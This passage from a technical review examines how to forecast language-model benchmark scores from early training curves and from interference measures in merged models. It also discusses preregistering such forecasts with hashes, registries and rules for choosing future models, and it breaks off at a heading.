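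Picking the model with the lower loss so far fails when a setting takes effect only later. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models and froze part of the weights in half of them, starting after the first 20% of training. The early loss curves couldn't show this change, and picking the model that was ahead at that point was right for 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had read a description of the change, correctly predicted which model would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs.

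They also replayed ten sweeps of original training runs from two public projects. Completing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in each sweep gave a final loss that was, on average, above the best run's by no more than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. To do as well by continuing the runs with the lowest loss so far, a developer would have had to complete a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. Using the forecasts required 33.5% and 42.6% less training than that approach.

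On the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, the forecasts were no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead. A developer choosing among several fine-tunes of one model would have done just as well by comparing their losses after the first 20% of training. Even the run with the lowest final loss might not have the highest benchmark score.

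## Merged models and the failure of an internal interference measure

A merged model has no early training signals, so predictions of its score must rely on evidence from the fine-tuned models that go into it (the specialists) or from the merged model itself. Researchers have often looked for interference in these models, where the changes made for one task disturb those made for another, and have expected merges with more interference to score lower. A detailed test in 2026 found that the most direct measure of interference poorly predicts the scores of badly damaged merges.

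### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the recipe that many later merging methods modify. Subtracting the starting model's weights $\theta_0$ from a specialist's weights $\theta_t$ gives a task vector, $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$. The merge adds the scaled task vectors back to the starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t$$

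Suppose two weights of a starting model are 1.0 and 2.0. Fine-tuning on mathematics changes them to 1.4 and 2.1, and fine-tuning on code changes them to 0.7 and 2.5. The task vectors are (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.5), so with $\lambda = 1$ the merged weights are 1.1 and 2.6. The two changes to the first weight nearly cancel, so its merged value matches neither fine-tuned model. If this happens across many important weights, the merged model can lose both skills.

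Merges can fail even when the changes don't cancel each other out. Each specialist's later layers learned to work with the output of its own earlier layers, and in a merge they receive something different. With many tasks or a large $\lambda$, the total change can move the weights much further than any of the training runs did. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared starting model perhaps the most important condition for success and adds that similar training settings help. It also notes that no complete theory yet predicts which abilities survive a merge.

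*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that when two task vectors are added, the merged model's internal features are roughly the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. The difference between the merged model's features and this sum therefore looked like a natural measure of interference.

### The four-way difference

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured this remainder exactly. A model passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each layer to the next. Zhu ran the same prompt through four versions of a model and recorded the hidden state in each: the starting model ($h_0$), the model with only task vector A ($h_A$), the model with only task vector B ($h_B$), and the merge ($h_{AB}$). The interference at a given layer is

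$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0$$

In a simple example, a model's hidden state is a single number, the product of two weights, 2 and 3, so it starts at 6. Task vector A raises the first weight to 3, giving 9, and task vector B raises the second to 4, giving 8. If the effects added up, the merged state would be 9 + 8 − 6 = 11. It is actually 3 × 4 = 12, so the interference is 1. Halving both task vectors gives 7.5 for A, 7 for B and 8.75 for the merged model, and the interference falls to 0.25. Interference shrinks faster than the task vectors' own effects, which makes it hard to measure accurately.

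Zhu also measured interference in the output probabilities. Adding the two specialists' logits and subtracting the starting model's gives a prediction of what the merge would output without interference. The output-side ratio compares the merge's distance from this prediction with its distance from the starting model:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean JSD}(\text{merge, additive prediction})}{\text{mean JSD}(\text{merge, starting model})}$$

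JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL.

### Six tasks and a grid of mixing weights

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and six tasks: mathematics, code, instruction following, safety, summarisation and translation. For each task, Zhu trained an adapter with 16 columns in $B$, repeated the training with three random seeds, and scaled all the task vectors to the same overall size. Each pair of tasks had two mixing weights, and each weight took six values up to 1.2, which gave 36 mixtures per pair. Each prompt set contained 60 fixed prompts, and Zhu read the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. Smaller versions of the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. The protocol comes from a companion study by Zhu, Li and Cai, *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), which claims only a coarse ordering of unseen task families.

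Most of the interference at any layer came from earlier layers, and later layers amplified it. When Zhu removed it at the third or eighth layer, the rest of the network rebuilt it to at least 99% of its original size, and the output hardly changed. But removing it near the output lowered $R$. The reduction in $R$, averaged over five depths, was about 19% for a merge of code and safety models.

$R$ can also change because of its denominator, the difference between the merge's output and the starting model's. Putting the same code prompts into a standard instruction template reduced $R$ about twentyfold. The denominator grew from 0.025 to 0.32, while the numerator, which measures interference, didn't consistently shrink. If the numerator stays at 0.002, for instance, the larger denominator alone lowers $R$ from 8% to 0.6%. If a forecaster measured one merge with the template and another without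 it, the difference in $R$ would reflect the prompt formats more than the merges.

### Removing the interference from collapsed merges

Merging two tasks lowered scores only slightly, so Zhu looked for a setting in which merging failed. The specialists scored about 90% on code, but adding all six task vectors with a mixing weight of 1.5 lowered the score to 40%, 19% and 67% for the three seeds. If interference caused this drop, removing the interference should restore some of the lost score.

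For six tasks, the interference is the merged state minus the sum of the starting state and the six separate changes. Zhu subtracted the interference at the last token of the prompt and let the model continue. To pass the test, the subtraction had to recover at least 25% of the lost score, and it did not do so at any late layer. At the last layer tested, the code score did not change for any seed.

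A single correction may do too little, because the model creates new interference with every token it writes. Zhu therefore ran eight versions of the model in parallel (the starting model, the six specialists and the merge) and removed the interference at every token, in up to three late layers. The scores were between 25% and 39%, worse than before for two of the three seeds. In merges of three adapters on Qwen2.5-7B with a mixing weight of 2, removing the interference recovered at most 4% of the loss.

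Two results outside the registered tests were less clear. Removing the interference at the eighth layer recovered about 30% of the loss for two seeds but made the third much worse. Removing only a quarter of it at every token raised the code score for all three seeds, though barely for one, but it also made the specialists' answers less probable. Zhu doesn't explain the second result.

Zhu concludes that the task vectors cause the collapse and the interference only accompanies it. Reducing the mixing weight does help. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average loss on code fell from 30.2% with a mixing weight of 2 to 14.7% with 1.5 and 10.5% with 1. A forecaster knows the mixing weight before the merge and can use it without measuring anything.

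However, a measurement can predict a loss without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts rain. Interference could therefore help forecast scores even if removing it recovers none of the loss. Testing this requires comparing the interference measured in different merges with their scores.

### Ranking four merging methods

Zhu merged the same six task vectors with four methods:

- Task arithmetic adds them unchanged.
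- Trimming first keeps only the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector.
- TIES also trims, then picks a sign for each weight and averages the changes that have that sign.
- DARE drops 90% of the changes at random and multiplies the rest by ten.

The comparison included $R$ and two measurements of the hidden state. Representation bias, which comes from earlier work on repairing merges, is the average distance between the merge's hidden state and the specialist's on the same prompts. The state residual is the size of the interference divided by the size of the total change in the hidden state from the starting model to the merge, $\lVert I \rVert / \lVert h_{AB} - h_0 \rVert$. In the example with one hidden number, the bias is 3 for specialist A and 4 for specialist B, and the residual is 1/6. Zhu averaged both measurements over layers.

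These are the averages over three seeds with a mixing weight of 1.5:

| Method | Code score | $R$ | Representation bias | State residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 84% | 0.93 | 26.7 | 2.00 |
| Trimming only | 73% | 0.77 | 31.2 | 2.22 |
| Task arithmetic | 42% | 0.64 | 38.1 | 2.33 |
| DARE | 18% | 0.68 | 44.7 | 2.37 |

Both hidden-state measurements rise as the score falls. TIES is the best method but has the highest $R$, so someone who relied on $R$ would have rejected the TIES merge.

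Part of this reversal arose because Zhu first calculated $R$ with a separate additive prediction for each method. When all four methods shared one prediction, $R$ no longer ranked them backwards, but it provided almost no information about them, because it differed between methods by at most 0.015 while their scores differed by 60 to 90 points.

Zhu then tested the 7-billion-parameter model on the first 200 test questions of GSM8K and all 164 problems of HumanEval. Of the nine settings (three seeds with three mixing weights each), only one met the registered definition of collapse, an average loss of at least 25% on code relative to the specialists. In that setting, both hidden-state measurements ranked the four methods perfectly on both benchmarks, where the best and worst methods were about 35 points apart. $R$ varied by only 0.06, and its ranking was nearly unrelated to the scores. But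 $R$ ranked the methods correctly in seven of the nine settings, so on this model it failed only when the damage was heavy.

The state residual is based on the four-way difference, so interference did help to rank these merges when Zhu measured it in the hidden state, even though removing it repaired nothing. The ratio calculated from output probabilities is the measure that failed.

### From a ranking to a score

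Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so a useless measurement would rank them correctly by chance about 4% of the time. Repeating the comparison with other seeds shows that the result is stable for these four methods, but doesn't show whether it would hold for a fifth.

A simpler measurement, the length of the total weight change, might have worked as well. It would probably have put the methods in the same order without running any model. Trimming shortens the task vectors, and TIES shortens the total change further by averaging the trimmed vectors, whereas trimming alone adds them. DARE's rescaling preserves the average change but makes each task vector about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as long. Zhu's comparison of measurements includes the angle between task vectors but not the length of the total change.

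Even a measurement that ranks the methods perfectly may not forecast their scores well. Suppose a forecaster had benchmarked only the TIES and DARE merges in the table and used a straight line through those two points to predict the other scores. With representation bias, the line predicts 67.5% for trimming and 42.2% for task arithmetic, an average error of 3 points. With the state residual, it predicts 45% and 25%, an average error of 23 points. Guessing 51% for both, halfway between the two known scores, would have given an average error of 15.5 points. The two measurements rank the methods identically, but only representation bias predicts the scores better than this guess. These are four averages from one setting, so the good result for representation bias could be luck.

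Two of the four merges in this table, task arithmetic and DARE, are badly damaged, which makes a no-change forecast easy to beat. The starting model scored 95.8% on the same code test, 54 points above the task-arithmetic merge but only 12 above the TIES merge. With a mixing weight of 1, merges scored on average only 5.6 points below the specialists for two tasks, 3.2 for four and 12 for six. Zhu limits the conclusions about merging methods to collapsed merges, because the tests on the smaller model could detect a collapse but not small differences in skill.

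Both hidden-state measurements also require the finished merge. A developer can use them to avoid generating and checking answers, but not to choose in advance which models to merge.

### Rounding error in the hidden-state measurements

Zhu also tried to measure how much new interference each layer creates by feeding the same interference-free input to four versions of the layer and taking the four-way difference of their outputs. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the result was nearly identical for every pair of tasks and every kind of prompt, so it looked like a universal property of merging.

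According to Zhu, rounding error made up 75 to 90% of the measured interference. When Zhu repeated the calculation on the same inputs in 32-bit precision, the interference shrank to between 14% and 23% of its previous size, and its direction changed almost completely. Rounding error depends little on the task, which explains why the results had been so uniform.

The problem comes from subtracting nearly equal numbers, as with small KL values. Suppose the four states are 10 for the starting model, 10.16 and 10.10 for the specialists, and 10.2616 for the merge. The true interference is 0.0016. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.0625, so the four numbers round to 10, 10.1875, 10.125 and 10.25. The calculated interference is then −0.0625, which has the wrong sign and is about 40 times too large in magnitude.

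The main removal experiments used 32-bit precision, so this error doesn't explain their results. The same error could affect other studies that compare hidden states in 16 bits, particularly if they subtract several states from one another. In such studies, a uniform result across tasks is a reason to check the precision.

### Eighty-one registered predictions

Zhu registered 81 predictions before collecting the data for them, in dated files with hashes that would reveal later edits. Of the 14 in the original study, seven held, four failed, and three were split, meaning that the general claim was right but the predicted numbers were not. The other 67 belong to follow-up experiments, such as the attempts to repair collapsed merges.

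Of the original 14 predictions, nine had both a numerical probability and a clear outcome. Those probabilities averaged 59%, and five of the nine predictions (56%) were correct, so Zhu's confidence was about right, although nine cases are too few to say much about calibration.

Rounding error probably caused one of the failures. Zhu predicted that the interference created within the layers would be 1.3 to 2.0 times as large for one pair of tasks as for another. The 16-bit measurement gave a ratio of 1.02 to 1.15. The later 32-bit measurement, made at a single mixing setting, gave 1.81 to 1.90, within the predicted range. By then Zhu had registered a new prediction that the ratio would be below 1.5, and that prediction also failed.

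None of the 14 predicts a benchmark score. They concern the size, direction and removal of interference, so they are evidence of careful testing but not of an ability to forecast how well a merge will perform.

The paper is a preprint by a single author at UNSW Sydney, with no journal or conference listed. Zhu tested three starting models, each with at most 7 billion parameters and all with the same type of adapter. The failed repairs are the paper's strongest evidence because Zhu tried several forms of them on two models. The advice to rank merging methods by hidden-state measurements is based on only four methods.

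### Predicting from the models before the merge

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, had already found that hidden states predict failed merges better than conflicts between weights do. Unlike Zhu, they compared the specialists with each other, so their measurement can be made before merging. They ran them on five examples from every task and measured the distances between the specialists' last hidden states.

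If two specialists' hidden states on the same input are 2 and 10, any merged state is at least 4 away from one of them. So when specialists' states are far apart, any merged state is far from at least one of them. This argument doesn't show how much accuracy a merged model loses at a given distance.

To test the idea, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists with five methods. Hidden-state distance was significantly related to the loss for every method except DARE, but none of the four measures of weight conflict was. They report only p-values. If each pair counts as one observation, these correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 for the significant results and about 0.33 for the strongest weight measure. Hidden-state distance predicted the loss better here, but 28 overlapping pairs can't show that weight conflicts are irrelevant.

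They also used the measurement to decide which tasks to merge. In a group of eight adapters, the worst-affected task lost 70.8% of its score after merging. Replacing that task with more compatible ones reduced the worst loss to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another. This is useful evidence, but replacing a task already known to fail is easier than predicting that it will fail.

The merging method can matter a great deal in Cao and colleagues' results. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the weights lost 22% of the specialists' performance on average, and DARE lost 66%. Yet they also conclude that the choice of tasks matters far more than the method.

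The effect of the task does suggest a simple forecast that uses no internal measurement. The table shows how many points of accuracy each task lost when Cao and colleagues averaged eight Qwen2.5 specialists:

| Task | Lost by the 3B merge | Lost by the 7B merge |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Inference across genres (MNLI) | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Paraphrase or not (MRPC) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
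| Passage answers question (QNLI) | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 21.6 | 24.8 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Pronoun reference (WNLI) | 35.2 | 59.2 |

For a merge, the closest equivalent of the no-change forecast assumes that each task keeps its specialist's score. On the 7B model, this forecast is off by 14.6 points on average. A forecast that each task loses as much as it did on the 3B model is off by 4.5 points, a skill of 0.69. Without WNLI, where both forecasts do worst, the errors are 8.2 and 1.7 points, and the skill is 0.80. The second forecast requires the developer to make and test the smaller merge first, and it works only for tasks included in that merge, but any internal measurement should still have to beat it.

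### Mergeability as a property of a model or a pair

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tested a much larger set of measurements, but on image models. They fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP, a model that links images and text, on 20 classification tasks, and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For each pair they took 28 measurements of the weights, hidden states and gradients, then fitted a weighted sum of these to predict the merged model's accuracy relative to that of the fine-tuned models.

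They trained the predictor without any pair that involved a given task, then tested it on those pairs. The average correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and model. Differences between the specialists' gradients were the most useful measurements, and removing all the gradient measurements lowered the correlation by about 0.13 to 0.15.

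Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves a typical error of at least 71% of the standard deviation of the results, and a correlation of 0.45 leaves at least 89%. Zhou and colleagues also built the predictor to rank pairs, not to predict their accuracy. When they fitted it to minimise squared error instead, the correlation fell to about 0.15. A forecaster would need to convert the ranking into a predicted score and then measure its error in points.

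The results also bear on a dispute over whether mergeability is a property of each fine-tuned model. *Will it Merge?* (2026) argues that it largely is, and links it closely to how well the starting model already handled the fine-tuning data. It found that highly mergeable models stayed stable whichever group of models they were merged with. If this holds generally, a developer with 20 fine-tuned models could rate each one once instead of assessing 190 pairs. Zhou and colleagues object that this work covered only adapters and relied mainly on one merging method. In their experiments, the best predictors varied with the method, and the same measurement could predict a better merge with one method and a worse merge with another.

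Training length is another clue, since *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that specialists trained for too long merge worse. In the later stages of training they mostly memorise difficult examples, and four measures of conflict between the weights rise as training continues. This is compatible with the weak results that Cao and colleagues obtained for such measures, because weight conflicts may be a sign of overlong training but not of which tasks are compatible. Whoever trained the specialist already knows how long the training took without measuring weight conflicts.

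### Declining to predict

In *TwistedMerge*, Gong and Xu (2026) studied models whose internal units have to be matched before merging. Suppose a program matches the units of model A to those of B, B's to C's, and C's back to A's. If the three matchings are consistent, every unit returns to its original place. The cycle residual measures how far the matchings are from this consistency, and a large residual might seem to predict that the three models won't merge well.

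Across 120 collections of ordinary trained models, cycle residuals failed to predict how much merging would lower performance in settings left out of the fitting. Ordinary validation results were more informative. A large residual also doesn't show that a merge is impossible, because when Gong and Xu deliberately introduced an inconsistent matching in a small network, a standard correction removed the problem.

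They also found that merging adapters by averaging their factors gives unstable results, because different factors can represent the same adapter. For example, if the factors are single numbers, an adapter that adds 6 to a weight could be stored as 2 × 3 or as 6 × 1. Averaging its factors with those of another adapter, stored as 4 × 1, gives 3 × 2 = 6 in the first case and 5 × 1 = 5 in the second. Averaging the changes to the weight gives 5 in both cases. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the merging software averages the factors or the changes.

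Their method calculates an interval for the size of a suspected obstacle and compares it with two thresholds. If the whole interval is below the lower threshold, the method reports no obstacle, and if the whole interval is above the upper one, it reports an obstacle. Otherwise it gives no verdict and falls back on an ordinary merge or one with corrected matchings. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, a measurement of 0.4 ± 0.05 indicates an obstacle, while one of 0.2 ± 0.15 leads to no verdict. The method did not certify an obstacle in any of the ordinary collections.

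This rule concerns the structure of the matchings, not benchmark scores, but a score forecaster could use a similar one. If the predicted change is −3 points with an error of ±5, the forecaster could predict no change instead. Anyone testing such a method would have to include these cases in its average error, because leaving out the difficult merges can make the method look accurate.

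## Forecasts registered before the result

A forecaster who already knows the scores can make almost any method look accurate. Registration prevents this by recording the forecast and the scoring rule, with a date, before the result is known. OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-4, the large language model it released in 2023, but outsiders could check very little about them. Several papers from 2026 use stronger safeguards. Most of them concern other subjects, such as electricity prices or invented physics, but the same methods can be used, and the same mistakes made, in forecasting benchmark scores.

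### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, both extrapolated from smaller models that OpenAI had trained in similar ways. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own program code without using any partial results. Before training finished, it also registered a forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, using only information from before training started.

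The HumanEval forecast was not for the usual score. For a group of problems $P$, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Suppose the left-hand side is 2.4 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 1.2 for a model with a thousandth. It halves each time the compute grows a thousandfold, so the forecast for GPT-4 is 0.6, or a typical pass rate of $e^{-0.6}$, which is about 55%.

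The formula can't be used for a problem that a small model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It charted only the third-easiest group and called that forecast very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

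OpenAI doesn't explain this miss, but it may come from the HumanEval formula, whose predicted pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. If a few easy problems have ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, no amount of compute will bring the real pass rate that high. OpenAI's formula for the loss included a constant for error that more compute can't remove, but the HumanEval formula didn't.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and its chart gives compute only relative to GPT-4's. The GPT-4 Technical Report mentions the registration in one sentence, with no date and no public copy. Outsiders therefore couldn't refit the curve, inspect the other five groups or confirm when OpenAI had fixed the forecasts, though the registration could still stop OpenAI's own staff from adjusting a forecast after seeing the result. GPT-4 was also newly trained rather than modified from an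 existing model, so its forecasts can't be compared with a forecast of no change in score. OpenAI hoped that registering forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

### Models that do not yet exist

Registering a plan proves little if its author could already have tried it out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in research that uses language models to label data. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion, then register that prompt as if it were the first. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers make all their choices using current models, register them with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the analysis on the first eligible model that appears afterwards.

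They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about 50% of the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. A combination counted as a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

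Thomas and colleagues registered the plan on 25 March 2026. It covered mid-tier, general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared after that date on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The first, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false result with GPT 5.4, the most recent earlier model, and only one of them still did with Grok 4.20.

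GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models because it had come out only shortly before the registration. However, choosing it as the comparison did not make the result look better. Five combinations had produced a false result with GPT 5.3, the previous model, and none did with Grok 4.20.

Many of the false results may have been due to chance. A model that guessed on every pair of diaries would choose the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of experiments. Across all models in the study, 12 of the 44 false results on the diaries (27%) recurred with the next model, close to the rate expected from guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method blocks findings that arise by chance, but weaker evidence that it blocks prompts that reliably mislead models.

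Registration mattered more than how new the model was. Five combinations produced a false result with Grok 4.20, including four that had not done so with GPT 5.4. Someone who had waited for Grok 4.20 without registering anything could have tried all 11 combinations and reported one of those five. The wait for a new model was also short. A researcher who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days.

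A benchmark forecaster could use the same approach by registering a rule for choosing models, such as "the first twenty 4-bit copies of this starting model that other people upload after 1 November". Nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit the scores of models that didn't exist yet. But the forecaster can't measure a model's weights or output probabilities until someone has made it, so the forecast has to come later, and the forecaster could secretly run the benchmark first. Registering the complete formula and measurement code in advance removes most of the benefit of a secret run, because the model file then determines the forecast.

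The eligibility rule can still leave room for choice if it uses a vague term such as "popular fine-tunes". Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies, along with instructions for handling models that fail basic checks.

### Hashes, version histories and dates

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used a technical lock to prevent undisclosed changes to a plan. Zhang tested whether language models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, such as one in which force is proportional to speed. For each world, Zhang wrote a file containing the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts.

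Zhang then computed the file's SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Zhang put the hash in the file's header and tagged that version in the version-control system. At every later change to the project, a program recomputed the hash and rejected the change if the result didn't match the recorded one. When Zhang found a flaw in a plan, he or she corrected it in a new version with its own hash and tag, and kept the old version.

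Recording a hash of the plan file catches accidental edits and makes deliberate ones visible to anyone who has an earlier copy. It doesn't stop the project's owner from writing a new plan after seeing the results, computing a new hash and presenting the file as the original. Git, the most common version-control system, doesn't prevent this either, because it takes its dates from the author's own computer and the owner of a private project can rewrite the history before publishing it.

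In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's reading of official market notices improved forecasts of sudden price rises in Australia. They froze and hashed their plan on their own machines but didn't deposit it in a public registry. They acknowledge that the published hashes show the files are unchanged, "not when they were frozen".

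An outside timestamp proves that a forecast existed by a certain date, though not that the forecaster hadn't yet seen the result. Registries such as AsPredicted, which Thomas and colleagues used, and the Open Science Framework record when a plan is submitted. A forecaster who wants to keep the forecast private at first can publish only the file's hash, somewhere they can't backdate it. Once the result is known, they release the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

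### Scores that are already public

A forecaster may also register a plan in time but already have access to the answer. Lin and colleagues tested their method on prices from 15 August to 17 October 2026 and froze the first version of the plan on 13 October. By then, all five price spikes in the test period had happened and the prices were public. As a safeguard, neither the first author nor the analysis software had read those prices, but the only evidence for this is the team's own records.

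Modified models pose the same problem when uploaders publish benchmark scores on the models' pages. A forecaster who downloads a model from its page can hardly avoid seeing the scores. A language model that helps with the forecast may have been trained on the page or may find it through a web search. The simplest solution is to exclude every model with a published score on the benchmark being forecast. This doesn't rule out private test runs, and it may leave an unusual sample, since uploaders are probably more likely to publish good scores than bad ones.

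A published score may also differ from the score the forecaster's own test would produce. In September 2026, Nandakishore retested a small public model that answers fixed types of question about documents such as invoices and security alerts (*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*). Its accuracy was 76.7%, almost exactly the 76.6% on the model's page. But its soft accuracy, which gives partial credit according to the probability placed on each answer, was 0.509 instead of the reported 0.471, a difference too large to be sampling error. Nandakishore got 0.509 again with higher numerical precision and with an older version of the software, so the cause is probably in the publisher's own evaluation code or data. A registration therefore has to state whether it predicts the score on the page or the score from a specified test.

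### Failed predictions and broken plans

Registering predictions in advance is of little use if researchers report only the ones that succeed. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) reported all 42 of their registered predictions about a small language model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then lost this ability later in the same training run. Of these predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

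Li and Sreedhar classed a prediction as unscoreable if a measurement or intervention failed a check they had specified in advance. In one experiment, editing the training text to weaken the pronoun rule also damaged unrelated abilities. The model lost the rule, as predicted, but they didn't count this as a success. Their success rate is 65% excluding unscoreable predictions and 52% including them, and readers can calculate both from the ledger. A benchmark forecaster needs a similar category for models that won't load or tests that crash, with the conditions fixed in advance so that a wrong forecast can't be excused as a technical failure.

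The ledger doesn't show how difficult the predictions were. If 20 carefully made 8-bit copies are each predicted to score within 2 points of their starting model, those predictions will probably be right almost every time, and so will the no-change forecast. A ledger of benchmark forecasts therefore needs to list the reference forecast's error next to the method's in every row.

A record of someone's registered forecasts is complete only if they registered all of them in one place. Suppose someone privately registers ten forecasts for the same model, one at each whole number from 64 to 73. If the score falls between 63.5 and 73.5, one forecast will be within half a point, and the forecaster can publish that one and leave out the rest. Thomas and colleagues discuss this problem and two partial remedies. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical registrations, and the Open Science Framework makes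 every registration public after a set period. Neither stops someone from spreading forecasts over several registries or accounts.

Nandakishore's plan required freezing all choices before the first look at the test data, but another clause exempted the retest of the published scores because it involved no fitting. Nandakishore ran the retest on all 400 test cases before freezing the plan. In the paper, Nandakishore reports this as a failure to meet the plan's timing requirement and treats the retest as unregistered. Nandakishore also acknowledges that the time of the freeze is self-reported and supported only by the author's own files.

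Readers can use this disclosure to identify which results deserve the extra trust that registration brings. It doesn't cover breaches that authors don't notice or don't report.

A registered plan can also be a bad one. Nandakishore's plan included a rule for choosing among several methods of correcting the model's confidence, and the rule led to a method that overfitted the first half of the test cases. On the other half, that method's loss was 0.774, compared with 0.703 for no correction and 0.536 for the simplest method. Nandakishore kept the registered choice and reported that the hypothesis had failed. Without the registration, Nandakishore could easily have switched to the simplest method and reported a success.

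Lin and colleagues made 44 amendments to their plan before the final freeze, many in response to results on older data. Such changes are legitimate as long as the test data remain unseen, but readers have to check when each one was made and what the researchers knew at the time.

### Rankings that change with the answer key

The choice of evaluation rules can determine which method looks better, even when the models and forecasts are fixed. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) showed this in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, using two systems that extract facts from documents, such as who founded a company. They kept both systems' predictions on 498 documents fixed and compared how much worse each system did on facts spread over several sentences than on facts within one sentence.

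With the original answer key, the first system's gap was 0.031 larger than the second's, a clear difference. With a revised key that added facts missing from the original, it was 0.005 smaller, practically a tie. Neither system's predictions changed, so whether the systems appeared to differ depended only on the key. Both systems were retrained versions of published ones, and the analysis was exploratory, so the result is better evidence about evaluation rules than about the original systems.

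Across the whole study, 13 comparisons changed order when an evaluation rule changed. Ten involved the threshold for how confident a system must be before its answer counts, and three involved the answer key. Lu and colleagues prove that merely renaming the categories in both the key and the predictions can't change ordinary accuracy scores. Their records contain 147 amendments, so finding out what was fixed when takes a lot of reading.

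Fixing the rules in advance prevents a forecaster from choosing the most favourable ones afterwards, but the rules could still be poor. If the registered answer key contains errors, a method may score well by predicting those errors. Also reporting the results under a corrected key, labelled as an addition, would show whether the conclusion depends on the errors.

### An invented registration

None of the studies of weights, output probabilities or early training signals described so far registered a forecast of the benchmark score of someone else's modified model. The closest are Zhu's 81 registered predictions about merging and the test runs, concerning training curves, that Zhao and colleagues fixed in advance for Tea Leaves. Other researchers may well have registered such forecasts, perhaps without writing a paper about them.

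In an invented example, a starting model scores 70.0% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A forecaster measures a 4-bit copy of the model and registers a forecast of 68.6%, with an 80% interval from 66.5% to 70.5%, meaning the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the score will fall in that range. The copy then scores 66.0%, below the interval.

The forecast missed by 2.6 points and the no-change forecast by 4.0, so the skill is 0.35. This takes no account of the interval, which was too high by half a point. The interval score measures both its width and its error. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the result $x$ with probability $1 - a$,

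$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{a}\max(l - x,\, 0) + \frac{2}{a}\max(x - u,\, 0)$$

and lower is better. For an 80% interval, $a$ is 0.2, so every point by which the result lies outside the interval costs 10. The registered interval gets

$$4 + 10 \times 0.5 = 9$$

A no-change interval of the same width, from 68 to 72, gets

$$4 + 10 \times 2 = 24$$

With this penalty, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the 80% interval they actually believe, with a 10% chance of the result falling on each side. Lowering the bottom of the interval by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by ten times as much whenever the result falls below the interval. Lowering it therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of such a result is more than one in ten. The same reasoning applies to raising the top.

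The comparison with a no-change forecast depends heavily on the width of the reference interval. An interval from 66 to 74, also centred on 70, would have scored 8 and beaten the registered forecast. The forecaster should therefore fix the reference interval in advance too. A fair choice would be wide enough to have contained 80% of the changes in earlier quantised copies.

The result is also noisy. If 7% of the answers flipped from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the measured loss of 4 points has a standard error of about 1 point. The registered interval could easily have missed by half a point just because of which questions were in the benchmark, so a good interval must allow for this noise as well as for errors in the method.

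### What the registration has to fix

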